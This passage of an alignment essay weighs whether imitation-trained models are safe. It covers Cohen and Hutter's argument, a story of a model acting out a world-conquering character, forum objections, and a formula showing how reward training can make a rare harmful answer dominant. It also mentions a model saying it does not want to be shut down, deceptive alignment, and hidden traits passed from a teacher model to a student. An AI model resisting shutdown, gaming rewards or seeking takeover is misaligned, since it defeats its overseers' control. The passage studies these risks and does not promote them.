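Cohen and Hutter also reply to a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a text model comes to believe that it is a superintelligent AI in a story. It predicts that the character takes over the world, and acts on that prediction. Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely. The danger comes from the imitated character's goal. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author wouldn't know how to take over the real world, so a faithful imitation of the author wouldn't contain a working plan. But this protects people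 only if the model's skills come from imitation alone. A model that had learned through other training to break into computers could use that skill while playing the character.

### Responses to Cohen and Hutter

People had begun to discuss Cohen and Hutter's preprint by April 2024, when someone linked to it on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter who pointed out that nobody has data on people with total power also argued that people's failure to take over the world is little evidence of what they want, because nobody has been able to.

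Another participant replied that most people lose interest in more wealth once they have plenty, and that very few would want ten trillion dollars without broad consent. The commenter disagreed and would have been surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people wanted it. The participant also expected many imitators to exist at once and to gain power gradually, as people usually do. The commenter said this supported the opposing view, since the imitators would then be safe mainly because none had enough power.

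This objection weakens the first half of the general argument more than the second. The history of failed attempts at world domination is weak evidence that a far more capable imitator wouldn't try to take over the world. But the claim that very few people would accept extinction, which would kill their own families and friends, doesn't depend on that history.

A critic in a separate discussion objected that a system able to replace a researcher couldn't just learn from records and then stop. People who work on a project for months keep working things out, so the system would also have to keep changing its parameters as it worked. The critic expected that the method for doing this wouldn't involve imitation. If so, Cohen and Hutter could be right about pure imitators, but the systems that matter most wouldn't be pure imitators. A supporter of using imitation for alignment hoped, much as Harris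 had with Bob, for a faithful copy of a researcher that could run faster as hardware improved, but conceded that imitation wasn't yet faithful enough.

### When reward training follows imitation

Christiano considered imitation safer than training on people's ratings, which can reward a model for earning high ratings in harmful ways. Leading language models combine the two methods. Their training uses a penalty, which Cohen and colleagues found unreliable, to keep the rewarded model close to one that only predicts.

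A standard result shows what this combination does. Let b(a) be the predictive model's probability for an answer a, r(a) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty. The best balance of reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

b(a) · e^(r(a)/β)

Suppose the predictive model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, and all its other answers earn the same reward. If the harmful answer earns 14β more, its odds rise by a factor of about 1.2 million, and the trained model gives it about 55 percent of the time. The general argument would have covered an answer this rare in imitation, but the reward has made it the most likely one.

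This is why today's models are weak evidence for either side. A model that behaves badly may be copying people or characters who behave badly, or pursuing reward or an aim that formed while it was learning to predict. A model that behaves well may have picked up human decency from its training text, or its developers may have rewarded it for seeming decent. Some people took a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down as a sign that training on ratings makes deceptive alignment more likely. Christiano didn't think this interpretation was reasonable. Real people and fictional characters often say they don't want to die, so a plain imitator might say much the same.

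The same problem affects some proposals for copying a trusted person. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* considers using about ten rounds of reward training to get a capable model to act exactly like a particular alignment researcher. The aim is pure imitation, but the model has to imitate the researcher even in situations the training didn't cover. Ten rounds might select either a downstream copy of the researcher or an upstream optimizer that has worked out whom to imitate.

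The cause of even simple behaviour can be hard to trace. In their 2026 wolf experiment, Nief and colleagues could tell why their student model favoured wolves because they had chosen the teacher's favourite animal and questioned the student before and after training. Someone who saw only the finished model might have attributed the preference to the human writing it first learned from or to a reward for lively answers, and probably would not have suspected the lists of numbers that caused it.

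When a leading model does something harmful during a long task, its developers have many more possible causes to consider. They can run the predictive model it came from for comparison, but that model often lacks the skill to get far enough to face the same choice. If the predictive model does nothing harmful, it may have had better aims, or it may never have had the opportunity.
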